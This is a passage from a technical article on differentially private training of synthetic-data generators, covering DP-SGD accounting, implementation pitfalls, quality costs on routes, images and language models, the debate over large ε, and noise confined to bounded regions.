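The training code computes the weights from the noisy sums, the starting weights and the settings, without reading the private data again. By post-processing, the run's ε covers the final weights, every intermediate version, and every sample drawn from any of these weights.

In the farmhouse example, 1,000 samples from a model with ordinary training revealed Alice's presence in the data about 99.8% of the time. Suppose the organisation instead trains with DP-SGD at ε = 3.14 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and that without her record, the chance of at least one of 1,000 samples landing near the farmhouse is one in a million. With her record, the chance is at most about 33 in a million, which is e^3.14 ≈ 23 times the original chance plus 10 in a million for δ. This bound applies to the whole release, so each sample adds nothing to ε.

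In a GAN, only the discriminator's gradients need noise, and the privacy accountant counts only the discriminator's steps, however many the generator takes. The organisation can publish both networks.

A diffusion model's denoiser trains on real records at every step. For each record in the batch, the code picks a noise level, adds that much noise to the record and computes a gradient from the denoiser's error. DP-SGD then clips each record's gradient and adds privacy noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The code may average a record's gradient over several noise levels, as long as it clips after averaging, because the record still contributes one vector no longer than the clipping bound C. The noise added to the records doesn't count towards the privacy guarantee, because it doesn't limit the length of a gradient.

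Sampling uses only the trained weights and fresh randomness, so post-processing covers it too.

### Everything that touches the private data counts

The accountant's figure covers only the privacy loss from the noisy sums. If any other part of the pipeline reads the private data, the organisation has to add that part's privacy loss or show that there is none.

The privacy loss from tuning is easy to overlook. Suppose the organisation tries 20 learning rates in the 10,000-step run and keeps the best model. Together the trials make 200,000 noisy steps on the same data. The central-limit formula gives μ ≈ 3.0 for all 20 trials, and ε rises from 2.8 to about 17. Comparing the models on private validation records adds further privacy loss. The organisation can avoid this extra loss by choosing its settings on public data.

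Many image generators also include an encoder, which compresses each image before it reaches the denoiser, and a decoder, which turns the denoiser's output back into an image. If the organisation trained the decoder on private images without DP, the decoder may reproduce parts of them in any sample, however private the denoiser is. The encoder causes a problem even if nobody releases it, because when one training image changes the encoder, it changes the compressed version of every other image. The sum of gradients can then change by more than C. Both networks need either public training data or their own DP guarantee.

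Some generators need an input for each sample, such as a caption or the start of a route. If those inputs come from private records, each sample may reveal its input directly. A route generator given a resident's home address will start the route there, whatever ε its weights were trained with. The inputs must come from a public list or from a differentially private mechanism whose privacy loss the organisation adds to the total.

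In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) show how often software gets such steps wrong. They ran DP programs on pairs of neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, and forced the noisy steps to return the same outputs for both. If anything outside those steps still differed, private data had reached code that should not depend on it. They also checked whether the inputs to each noisy step differed by more than its declared sensitivity.

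Tests of 12 open-source libraries found 13 violations of differential privacy, several of them in tools for synthetic data. The library dpmm took the range of each column from the private data, so one extreme value could change the set of possible outputs. The MOSTLY AI engine could run two noisy analyses on the same column, each with the full ε, but count only one. The tests found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two libraries for DP-SGD, though this does not prove that they have none.

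### The batches in the code must match the proof

The accountant's formula for the 10,000-step run assumes Poisson batches. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and splits it into equal-sized batches, which is faster and suits hardware that requires fixed batch sizes. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later projects have done the same.

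Chua and colleagues measured the gap for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise multiplier σ | ε with Poisson batches | ε with shuffled batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

With σ = 0.5, shuffling gives almost no benefit over reading the data in a fixed order, for which ε is about 11.0. Shuffling puts each record in exactly one batch per pass, and every batch has the same size, so the sums of the other batches help an observer work out which batch contains the record. The comparison uses gradients chosen to leak as much as possible. Real gradients may leak less, but a DP guarantee has to hold for the worst case, so an organisation that shuffles cannot claim the ε calculated for Poisson sampling.

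Drawing a fresh random batch of fixed size at every step does not solve the problem either. A new record that enters a full batch replaces another, so the sum can change by 2C. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that the organisation needs exactly twice as much noise for the same guarantee. With 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 0.80 for Poisson batches but 12.98 for fixed-size ones.

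But Poisson batches vary in size, and memory is limited. Recent large language models trained with DP therefore use Poisson batches with a maximum size, dropping records from any batch that exceeds it. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) explains that this brings back the doubled sensitivity whenever a batch is full. The proofs also require the batch sizes to stay secret, but a server that receives gradients from many devices can learn the batch size by counting the messages.

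They add a random number of dummy records with zero gradients before dropping any records. The dummies hide the true batch size. If somebody's record is missing from a full batch, an extra dummy can take its place in the proof, so the sum again moves by at most C. In their experiments, the privacy loss rose by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. That would be about 16 dummies per batch in the run with batches of 256.

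### What the code divides by

At the end of each step, the code divides the noisy sum by a number to get an average. If that number is a constant fixed in advance, such as 256, the division is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. But if the number depends on the private data, the proof for the noisy sum no longer covers the result.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. Suppose the code divides by N · q, where N is the number of records. Adding one record makes the divisor slightly larger and the noise in every coordinate slightly smaller. A single coordinate reveals almost nothing about the size of the noise, but an observer can measure the spread across all of a model's coordinates, and there may be millions. The leak therefore grows with the number of weights, while the standard guarantee does not depend on that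 number.

The divisor has also changed between versions of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. According to the paper's version table, releases 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual size of each batch, 0.14 and 0.15 divide by N · q, and 1.0 to 1.5.4 divide by N · q rounded down to a whole number. With rounding, most neighbouring pairs of datasets have the same divisor, and Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantee holds for those pairs. But if the extra record takes N · q past a whole number, the divisor increases by 1.

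The paper reports tests of single training steps from four published methods, two of which generate images, on datasets of four and five records. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. A further test of a 1.0 release used three and four records with q = 0.5, so the divisor rose from 1 to 2. These conditions exaggerate the effect, which was the purpose of the paper's tiny datasets and heavy noise. For realistic dataset sizes, the paper proves a weaker guarantee than the standard one but does not measure the actual leakage.

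A rough calculation suggests that large datasets can be affected too. Suppose the run with 50,000 records trains a million weights and divides by N · q. An observer who sees every update has 10 billion noise values and can estimate the size of the noise to within about 0.0007%. One extra record changes that size by 0.002%, or 2.8 standard errors, far more than the μ of 0.67 for the rest of the run. Like the observer in the guessing game, this one has to know the other records well enough to separate the gradients from the noise. Someone who sees only samples would find the change much harder to detect.

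Dividing by N · q reveals only the size of the dataset. Under replace-one, that size is public and both neighbours have the same N. Under add-or-remove, it is private, because an observer who knows all the other records can use it to tell whether the last one is present. Lebeda and colleagues noticed the problem earlier and called it "only a small detail" for Poisson batches, but the calculation above suggests that it matters for a large network. The repair is simple. Cebere and colleagues, who found the same fault in Opacus, recommend that users enter the dataset size themselves or, if it isn't public, release it with differential privacy and count that release towards the total privacy loss.

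Dividing by the actual batch size is harder to justify, because the update then nearly reveals the batch size, which the amplification proofs require to stay secret. With a million weights, an observer can estimate the scale of the noise from one update to within about 0.07%, while adding or removing one record in a batch of 256 changes that scale by 0.4%.

### Population facts and repeated facts

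Even a correct implementation of DP-SGD does not protect facts about a population, as in the smoking study. A route generator trained with it can still learn that most workers at an industrial estate arrive by the same road at seven in the morning.

A fact that appears in many of one person's records also gets much less protection if the unit of privacy is a single record, because DP-SGD limits the influence of each unit the code clips. To protect everything from one person, the code has to sample people instead of records, add up each person's gradients and clip the total to C.

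Removing duplicates before training reduces repetition, but it also uses the private data. One record can determine whether its near-copies stay in the dataset, so removing that record may change the sum of gradients by more than C.

Even per-person protection doesn't cover a secret that many people have recorded. If 40 employees mention the same door code in their messages, removing any one employee leaves 39 who mention it, so a model trained with a small ε per employee may still learn the code.

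## What does DP-SGD cost in the quality of the generated data?

DP-SGD makes generated data less accurate. The loss of accuracy can be small when the training data is a large collection of simple images and severe when it is a small collection of routes. This loss is the main reason organisations instead add noise to the generated samples, which leaves training unchanged.

### Why clipping and noise hurt a generator

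In the run with 50,000 records, batches of 256 and σ = 1, the clipped gradients in a batch add up to a vector of length at most about 256C, which they reach only if they all point the same way. The noise has standard deviation C in every coordinate, so if the model has a million weights, the noise vector has length about 1,000C and each update is mostly noise. Training can still work because the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels, while the gradients keep a similar direction for many steps.

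Larger networks get noisier updates because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping limits gradients to the same maximum length regardless of the network's size.

Training for longer is also costly. When σ is well above 1, the central-limit formula gives the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient as

σC/B ≈ C√T / (Nμ)

where B is the batch size, T the number of steps, N the number of records and μ the privacy level. At the same μ, four times as many steps double the noise in each update, while ten times as many records reduce it to a tenth.

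Small batches increase the noise per coordinate because σ then falls to a level where each step leaks much more. In the 50,000-record run, the noise per coordinate is 0.39% of C. At the same μ and number of steps, it would be about 0.85% with batches of 64 and 0.30% with batches of 2,560.

Diffusion models normally train with small batches, many steps and very large networks. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) warn that these choices may not work well with DP-SGD. To address this, they average each record's loss over K noise levels before clipping, which reduces the variance of the loss in proportion to 1/K but takes more computation.

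Clipping also harms quality, separately from the noise, because shrinking only the long gradients can change the direction of the sum of all the gradients. The three gradients in the earlier two-weight example add up to (−3.7, 8.4) before clipping and (0.7, 1.2) after it, so clipping makes the first weight move in the opposite direction. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, measured gradient lengths of 12 ± 10 in ordinary GAN training, whereas a typical clipping norm is 4. A higher clipping norm C would distort the sum less but would require more noise.

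### Routes through Porto and Beijing

In *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) measured how much DP-SGD reduces the quality of generated location data. They used 1,559,209 taxi trajectories from Porto and 69,504 trajectories from GeoLife, a dataset of 182 people's movements, mostly in Beijing. They trained generators without DP-SGD and with it at ε = 10, with one trajectory as the unit of privacy. They ran each configuration five times, each time comparing 3,000 synthetic trajectories with 3,000 real ones on eleven metrics.

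These are the averages for a diffusion model that takes no input from real routes. Lower is better except for the overlap of busy areas:

| Metric | Porto, no DP | Porto, ε = 10 | GeoLife, no DP | GeoLife, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between point maps, on a grid (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.404 |
| Difference between point maps, without a grid (sliced Wasserstein distance) | 0.0033 | 0.0027 | 0.0097 | 0.0392 |
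| Largest gap between the two sets of points | 2.1 km | 3.1 km | 5.8 km | 8.2 km |
| Error when counting points near a location | 11% | 15% | 12% | 44% |
| Overlap of busy areas | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Largest gap between paired routes | 1.2 km | 1.3 km | 1.7 km | 5.8 km |
| Average distance between paired routes | 0.67 km | 0.71 km | 1.2 km | 5.2 km |
| Total distance between paired routes after aligning their points | 54 km | 64 km | 231 km | 1,030 km |
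| Difference in route lengths | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| Difference in route diameters | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.205 |
| Difference in start and end patterns | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

DP-SGD made ten of the eleven metrics worse on each dataset. On Porto, the exception was the sliced Wasserstein distance, which Buchholz and colleagues regard as an outlier. The Porto routes generated with DP-SGD kept the overall shape of the city's traffic but did not reproduce the road network, so they may still be useful for coarse density maps. Buchholz and colleagues call the GeoLife results largely unusable. GeoLife has 22 times fewer trajectories than Porto, and even at ε = 50 its sliced Wasserstein distance was 2.5 times that of the model without DP. DP-SGD also made training five to ten times slower.

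The GeoLife result looks even worse when the privacy guarantee is calculated per person instead of per trajectory. Users contributed about 380 trajectories each on average, so ε = 10 per trajectory becomes an ε of about 3,800 per person.

### Conditioning inputs as a second leak

Private data can reach the synthetic routes through training, which DP-SGD covers, or through conditioning information. Conditioning information consists of facts about a real route that the model receives when it generates a new one. DiffTraj, the diffusion model in these experiments, can take eight such facts, including the departure time, the average speed and the start and end areas. Without any privacy protection, these facts reduced DiffTraj's sliced Wasserstein distance on Porto by 84%.

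An earlier model called LSTM-TrajGAN takes whole routes as input, and overtraining can lead it to return them almost unchanged.

Buchholz and colleagues therefore designed a private embedding, which works as follows:

1. Draw a fixed number of routes at random from a set that was not used for training.
2. Compress each route to eight numbers with a layer of a neural network.
3. Scale the eight numbers down if their absolute values add up to more than 1.
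4. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each number.
5. Expand the noisy numbers to the size the generator needs.

Replacing one route changes its eight numbers by at most 2 in total, so the Laplace mechanism gives ε-differential privacy under replace-one. But at ε = 10 the average size of the noise is 0.2, while that of the eight numbers is at most 0.125, so the noise hides most of the route.

Buchholz and colleagues tested the embedding on DiffTraj, a GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress routes and reconstruct them. They also ran PrivTrace, an older DP method without neural networks, which divides the map into cells and learns the probabilities of moving between them. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

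| Generator | Porto, no DP-SGD | Porto, DP-SGD | GeoLife, no DP-SGD | GeoLife, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no input | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.404 |
| Diffusion, private embedding | 0.042 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.260 |
| VAE, no input | 0.061 | 0.205 | 0.146 | 0.372 |
| VAE, private embedding | 0.069 | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.294 |
| GAN, no input | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.264 | 0.220 |
| GAN, private embedding | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.203 |
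| PrivTrace, ε = 10 | – | 0.472 | – | 0.300 |

Without privacy guarantees, diffusion with unprotected inputs gave the best results on Porto, although the VAE beat it on most GeoLife metrics. Under DP-SGD, the GAN did best overall, but its lead on Porto is small, and the error margins are wide because each configuration was run only five times. On GeoLife, PrivTrace reproduced busy areas and start and end patterns better than the GAN did. PrivTrace might also do better with other settings, since its public code and its paper use different values.

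### Does the GAN have the same guarantee?

A more serious problem with the GAN result is that Buchholz and colleagues added noise only to the generator's gradients and trained the discriminator on real routes without DP. They argue that this is safe as long as nobody releases the discriminator, and they rely on the standard proof for DP-SGD.

That proof assumes one record affects only one gradient in the batch. Here, one real route changes the discriminator's weights, which changes the gradient of every route the generator produces. With a batch of B routes, the sum of the clipped gradients can change by up to 2BC instead of C. The discriminator's weights also depend on earlier batches, so the benefit of random batches does not carry over to the generator.

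A GAN with unprotected discriminators can have a privacy guarantee, but its privacy loss has to be calculated differently. Chen and colleagues also leave the discriminators unprotected, and they prove that the privacy loss of each generator step then grows in proportion to the batch size. They reduce this privacy loss by training many discriminators on separate parts of the data and using a random one at each step. Bie and colleagues avoid the problem by protecting the discriminator.

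The trajectory GAN's ε of 10 is therefore unproven, and the comparison with diffusion may not be at equal privacy. This could also help explain why DP-SGD barely harmed the GAN. Buchholz and colleagues suggest a related reason, that only about half of the GAN's weights received noise.

### Images

Diffusion models have done better than other generators on images. Researchers usually score generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an image-recognition network to compare the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Researchers also train a classifier on the generated images and test it on real ones. In the results below, the privacy guarantee applies to each individual training image.

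At ε = 9.32, the private GAN of Bie and colleagues did well on handwritten digits and poorly on faces:

| Dataset | FID, no DP | FID, DP | Classifier accuracy, no DP | Classifier accuracy, DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.4 | 12.8 | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 16.5 | 62.3 | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 30.0 | 170.8 | 92.0% | 82.4% |

Part of the quality loss in earlier private GANs came from poor tuning. The noise weakens only the discriminator, so the generator becomes too strong for it. Training the discriminator for 50 steps per generator step, instead of one, improved the MNIST FID from about 205 to 18.5 at the same ε.

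Dockhorn and colleagues reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST with a diffusion model at ε = 1, about the same as the GAN at ε = 9.32. They argue that diffusion suits DP-SGD because its training loss is simple and each denoising step is easier than producing a whole image at once.

More recent methods have narrowed the gap. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) presents FETA-Pro, a diffusion method that lost 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points of classifier accuracy on four datasets at ε = 10. Its FIDs were still two to three times as high as without noise, for example 20.0 against 7.0. For more varied images, Cheng and colleagues list private diffusion models with FIDs of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 on small CelebA faces, both at ε = 10.

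Using a privacy budget to generate synthetic data can produce more accurate classifiers than using it to train them directly. *DP-DocLDM* (2025) reports this for Tobacco3482, a small set of scanned documents. Two classifiers reached 44–46% and 71–74% accuracy when trained directly with DP, and both reached 78–82% when trained on private synthetic documents.

Good average scores can hide losses in quality, though. *StraightDP* (2026) compares two private models at ε = 1 with FIDs of 62.7 and 66.7. The model with the better FID was 3.5 times worse on a measure of how useful its labelled images were, because FID barely changes when an image belongs to the wrong class. Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *Differential Privacy Image Generation with Reconstruction Loss and Noise Injection* that private training erased the stripes on clothes and turned bag handles into black patches, even though the scores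 looked good.

### Text and VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained with DP from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These are some of its test scores, in percent:

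| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no DP | GPT-2 1.5B, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. It also reports that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. By the calculation used for the 50,000-record run, the noise in VaultGemma's average gradient has a length of about 4% of C, compared with almost four times C in that run. Google used 2,048 specialised chips, and few organisations have enough data or computing power to train at this scale.

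A test on about a million training samples found no memorisation in VaultGemma. However, the model's privacy guarantee does not cover facts that appear in many training sequences. Google Research's list of privacy posts, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, shows no successor to VaultGemma between December 2025 and early October 2026.

Starting from an ordinary pretrained model and using DP only to fine-tune it on the private data loses less quality, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then asked the model to write articles and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

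For articles about AI, the share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after fine-tuning without DP. With DP, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so private fine-tuning added almost no knowledge. For science articles, the share rose from 52.1% to 56.1% without DP and to about 53.5% with DP at either ε.

The private models also made false claims in place of what they had failed to learn, possibly because noise spreads probability over more of the possible next words. VaultGemma had a similar problem when writing about science, with 39.5% of its claims supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3.

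### Rare records lose the most

DP is meant to hide a fact that appears in only one record, but it can also obscure facts about small groups, because those appear in few records.

In the 50,000-record run, each record enters about 51 batches. Even if its clipped gradient always pointed the same way, it would push the weights by at most 51C in total. The noise in that direction adds up to about 100C over 10,000 steps, which hides the record's effect, as intended. Ten similar records could push by 510C and stand out, but only if their gradients stayed closely aligned throughout training, which is unlikely. A pattern shared by thousands of records is much easier to learn.

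Clipping adds to the imbalance. A model usually fits common records first, so rare ones tend to keep producing large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported unequal losses in accuracy in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019).

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear in the training data before a model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. Without DP, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With DP at ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and it did not study groups of people. But it suggests that a private generator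 could miss a rare disease or a village's bus route while its average scores look fine.

GANs can also collapse into producing a few kinds of sample. In one long private run, Bie and colleagues found that many of the generated sixes and sevens had become slight variations of the same image.

An organisation could sample a rare group more often during training, but this would increase the privacy loss of the group's members. So the people an ordinary generator exposes most, like Alice in her farmhouse, are also the ones private synthetic data represents worst.

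### The dispute over large ε

Many of these results use an ε near 10. Buchholz and colleagues chose it because smaller values would have cost more quality.

Critics reply that the guarantee gives almost no protection at that level. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a survey in which each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.9997 and lies otherwise. This satisfies DP with ε = 8. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) describes a procedure that publishes one person's record with probability 0.99 if that person is in the database and one in a million if not. An ε of about 13.8 allows this.

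Companies have used ε values in this range. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2020) cites reports that Apple used ε = 14 in iOS 10 and that Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of DP, called values that high pointless. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that organisations using a large ε must test their protection empirically, which removes the main attraction of a formal guarantee.

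Some evidence supports the usual defence that real attackers are weaker than the observer in the guessing game. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the same concern as the critics but notes that the US Census Bureau found protection against an attack even at a larger ε.

Taken alone, the ε of a long DP-SGD run also overstates the risk, as it did for the 50,000-record run. If the total privacy loss is roughly normal, ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 2. An observer who sees every update is then right at most 84% of the time, and detects at most 37% of records at a 1% false alarm rate. This is much better protection than the survey gives, but it is still weak against such an observer.

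Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference on fine-tuned language models in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a random training record above a random record not used in training, so guessing scores 0.5. Their strongest attack averaged 0.98 to 1.00 without DP and 0.73 to 0.78 at ε = 8. A weaker attack scored close to 0.5 at ε = 8.

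These averages cover training methods with very different results. On one set of dialogues at ε = 8, the strongest attack still scored 0.98 when only the model's last layer was fine-tuned, but 0.69 with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

The scores may also overstate the leakage. At ε = 0.1, with a negligible δ and randomly chosen training records, DP limits the score to about 0.525, yet the same attack averaged 0.61 to 0.64. Either something other than leakage helped the attack, such as a difference between the two groups of records, or the training did not meet its stated ε.

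## What goes wrong when the noise is kept inside a ball?

An organisation that adds noise to generated samples may want to limit how far each sample can move, because a large change could put a taxi in a river or ruin an image. With this limit, the noisy sample always lies within some radius r of the original. The region it can occupy is an interval for a single number, a disc for a point on a map and a high-dimensional ball for an image or a whole route.

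The trouble is that the ball moves with the data. The support of a random procedure is the set of outputs it can produce. If changing one record moves the centre of the ball, the two datasets have different supports, and some outputs are possible under one dataset but impossible under its neighbour. For a set S of such outputs, the definition of DP with δ = 0 would require

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · 0 = 0

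The left side is positive, so the inequality fails for every finite ε.

### Outputs that only one dataset can produce

Alice's farmhouse shows how large δ then has to be. With her record, the generator emits her exact location in 1% of samples, and without it every sample lies at least 5 km away. Suppose the organisation now moves each sample by a random distance of at most 100 m. With her record, a released sample lands within 100 m of the farmhouse at least 1% of the time. Without it, no sample can land within 4.9 km. The inequality becomes

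0.01 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

so δ must be at least 0.01, however large ε is.

The same argument works for any memorised record. Suppose the generator emits the record with probability p, and every sample it could emit if trained without that record lies more than 2r from it. Then the ball around the record doesn't touch the balls around those samples, so δ is at least p however the noise is distributed inside each ball.

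In the guessing game, the observer says Alice's record is present whenever a sample lands near the farmhouse. This test never gives a false alarm, and it detects Alice from a single sample 1% of the time. That violates differential privacy with δ = 0, under which a test's detection rate can be at most e^ε times its false alarm rate, as an article in The Survey Statistician (2026) notes, so a test with no false alarms should detect nothing.

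Releasing more samples raises the minimum δ. Among 1,000 independent samples, at least one lands near the farmhouse with probability 0.99996, so δ for the whole release is at least that high. Even if only one sample in 65,536 is a copy, roughly the rate for a CIFAR-10 image that appeared once in the extraction experiments, δ for 1,000 samples must be at least about 0.015. The copying rate directly determines the minimum δ when the noise is kept inside a ball, whereas it hardly affected the privacy loss with Laplace noise.

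Allowing noise outside the ball wouldn't fix the release, though, because Laplace noise with a scale of 50 m also gave Alice no useful protection.

*General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation* (2023) points out that DP with a positive δ allows the output distributions of neighbouring datasets to have different supports. It limits how much probability can fall on outputs that only one of the datasets can produce.

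### Uniform noise on a line

Uniform noise makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a procedure computes a number a and adds noise drawn evenly from the interval between −r and r. On the neighbouring dataset the number is a + s, where s is the sensitivity and is at most 2r. The possible outputs are:

- from a − r to a + r under the first dataset
- from a + s − r to a + s + r under the second

Where these ranges overlap, both densities equal 1/(2r), so the privacy loss is zero. But a stretch of length s at the lower end is possible only under the first dataset, and its probability is s/(2r). Therefore

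δ = s/(2r)

for every ε. Accepting a larger ε doesn't allow less noise, because the densities in the overlap are already equal and no ε can cover an impossible output.

To reach δ = 0.000001, the organisation needs r = 500,000s. For the city that publishes its residents' mean travel distance, s is 0.1 km, so the noise would have to range up to 50,000 km in each direction, more than the Earth's circumference. An r of 1 km is more reasonable but gives δ = 0.05. If the city published the mean 100 times with fresh noise, an observer choosing between the two worst-case datasets would have a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one output that is impossible under one of them, and so of knowing for certain which dataset the city used.

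Changing the flat shape of the noise would not help at ε = 0. In that case DP limits the total variation distance to δ, as *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) explains. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In *Optimal Noise-Adding Mechanism in Additive Differential Privacy*, Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018) study symmetric noise in which larger values are never more likely than smaller ones. They prove that such noise satisfies DP with ε = 0 exactly when it falls between −s/2 and s/2 with probability at most δ. For uniform noise this probability is again s/(2r). They also prove that, for δ below one half, uniform noise has the smallest average size of any noise in this class that meets the condition.

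The factor of 500,000 therefore comes from ε = 0. Noise that becomes less likely with distance can be far smaller when ε is positive.

### Two balls in 512 dimensions

Generated samples usually consist of many numbers. For example, a route of 256 points, each with two coordinates, is a single point in 512 dimensions. Suppose the noise is uniform over a ball of radius r in that space, and changing one record moves the sample by r/5. The balls of possible outputs before and after the change share only about 2% of their volume, whereas in one dimension the two ranges would share 90% of their length.

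The shared region is shaped like a lens. A flat cut halfway between the two centres divides it into two equal caps, one from each ball. The cut lies 0.1r from each centre, so each cap has height h = 0.9r. *Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling of Feasible Regions Represented by R-Functions* (2026), a paper on sampling from constrained regions, gives a formula for the volume of a cap in d dimensions. For a cap no taller than r, its share of the ball's volume is

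½ · I_z((d + 1)/2, ½), with z = 1 − (1 − h/r)²

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software can compute. With h = 0.9r, z is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The two caps together give

I_0.99(256.5, 0.5) ≈ 0.023

The densities are equal inside the lens, so δ is the share of a ball that lies outside it, again for every ε:

| Dimensions | Volume shared at a distance of r/5 | δ |
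|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 512 | 2.3% | 0.977 |

This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 512 dimensions, a random point in the ball is on average 0.998r from the centre. Its direction is also nearly perpendicular to the line between the two centres, because the noise spreads over 512 directions and only one of them is along that line. By Pythagoras, the distance from the point to the other centre is about

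√(0.998² + 0.2²) · r ≈ 1.02r

which is just outside the other ball. An observer who knows both centres only has to measure two distances.

Weaker definitions that compare only nearby records don't avoid the problem, since records a fifth of a radius apart are already close. A much larger ball would work, but for δ = 0.000001 in 512 dimensions, its radius r must be about 9 million times the L2 sensitivity, which is 18 times the radius needed in one dimension. The Gaussian mechanism at the same δ and ε = 1 needs a standard deviation of about 4.2 times the sensitivity per coordinate, so its noise vector is only about 96 times the sensitivity in length.

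### Clamping, redrawing and projecting

Several other operations also keep outputs within limits, and they look much like noise in a ball. Their effects on privacy are very different. Suppose the city adds Laplace noise of scale 0.2 km to its mean, which gives ε = 0.5, and then applies one of these:

| Operation | Resulting guarantee |
|---|---|
| Clamp the noisy mean to the range 0 to 100 km | ε = 0.5, as before |
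| Redraw the noise until the result lies between 0 and 100 km | ε = 0.83 |
| Pull the noisy mean to within 0.5 km of the true clipped mean | δ at least 0.109, for any ε |

**Clamping** replaces a result of −0.3 km with 0 km. The limits are public and identical for every dataset, so clamping is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries* (2021) proves that, when inputs and outputs both lie between 0 and 1, adding Laplace noise and clamping the result is the most useful ε-private mechanism for a broad class of error measures. Chen and Hale (2022), in *The Bounded Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, object that clamped results collect at the ends of the range, which harms accuracy. This matters most when an end value has a special meaning, such as a variance of exactly zero.

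**Redrawing** avoids the pile-up but changes the probabilities. If the true mean is 0 km, half of the Laplace draws give negative results, and discarding them doubles the density of every remaining result. If the true mean is 0.1 km, only about 30% of draws give negative results, so the density rises by a factor of 1.44. At an output of 0 km, the ratio between the two densities therefore grows from e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 to about 2.30, which raises the privacy loss from 0.5 to 0.83.

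Both datasets can still produce every value in the range, so this isn't a failure of supports, and more noise repairs it. Holohan, Braghin and colleagues (2018), in *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, show that for δ = 0 the scale b has to satisfy

b ≥ Δ / (ε − ln(C(l + Δ)/C(l)))

where l is the lower end of the range and C(q) is the probability that one draw of noise around q lands inside the range. C also depends on b, so a program has to search for the smallest b that works. For the city it is about 0.36 km instead of 0.2 km. The increase approaches a factor of two when ε and the sensitivity are small, and disappears when the sensitivity equals the width of the whole range.

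Holohan and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier published method for training a private classifier, which redrew its noisy standard deviations until they were positive but didn't increase the noise, so it does not satisfy DP. They also show that doubling ε to be safe, as another method did, can be more than necessary.

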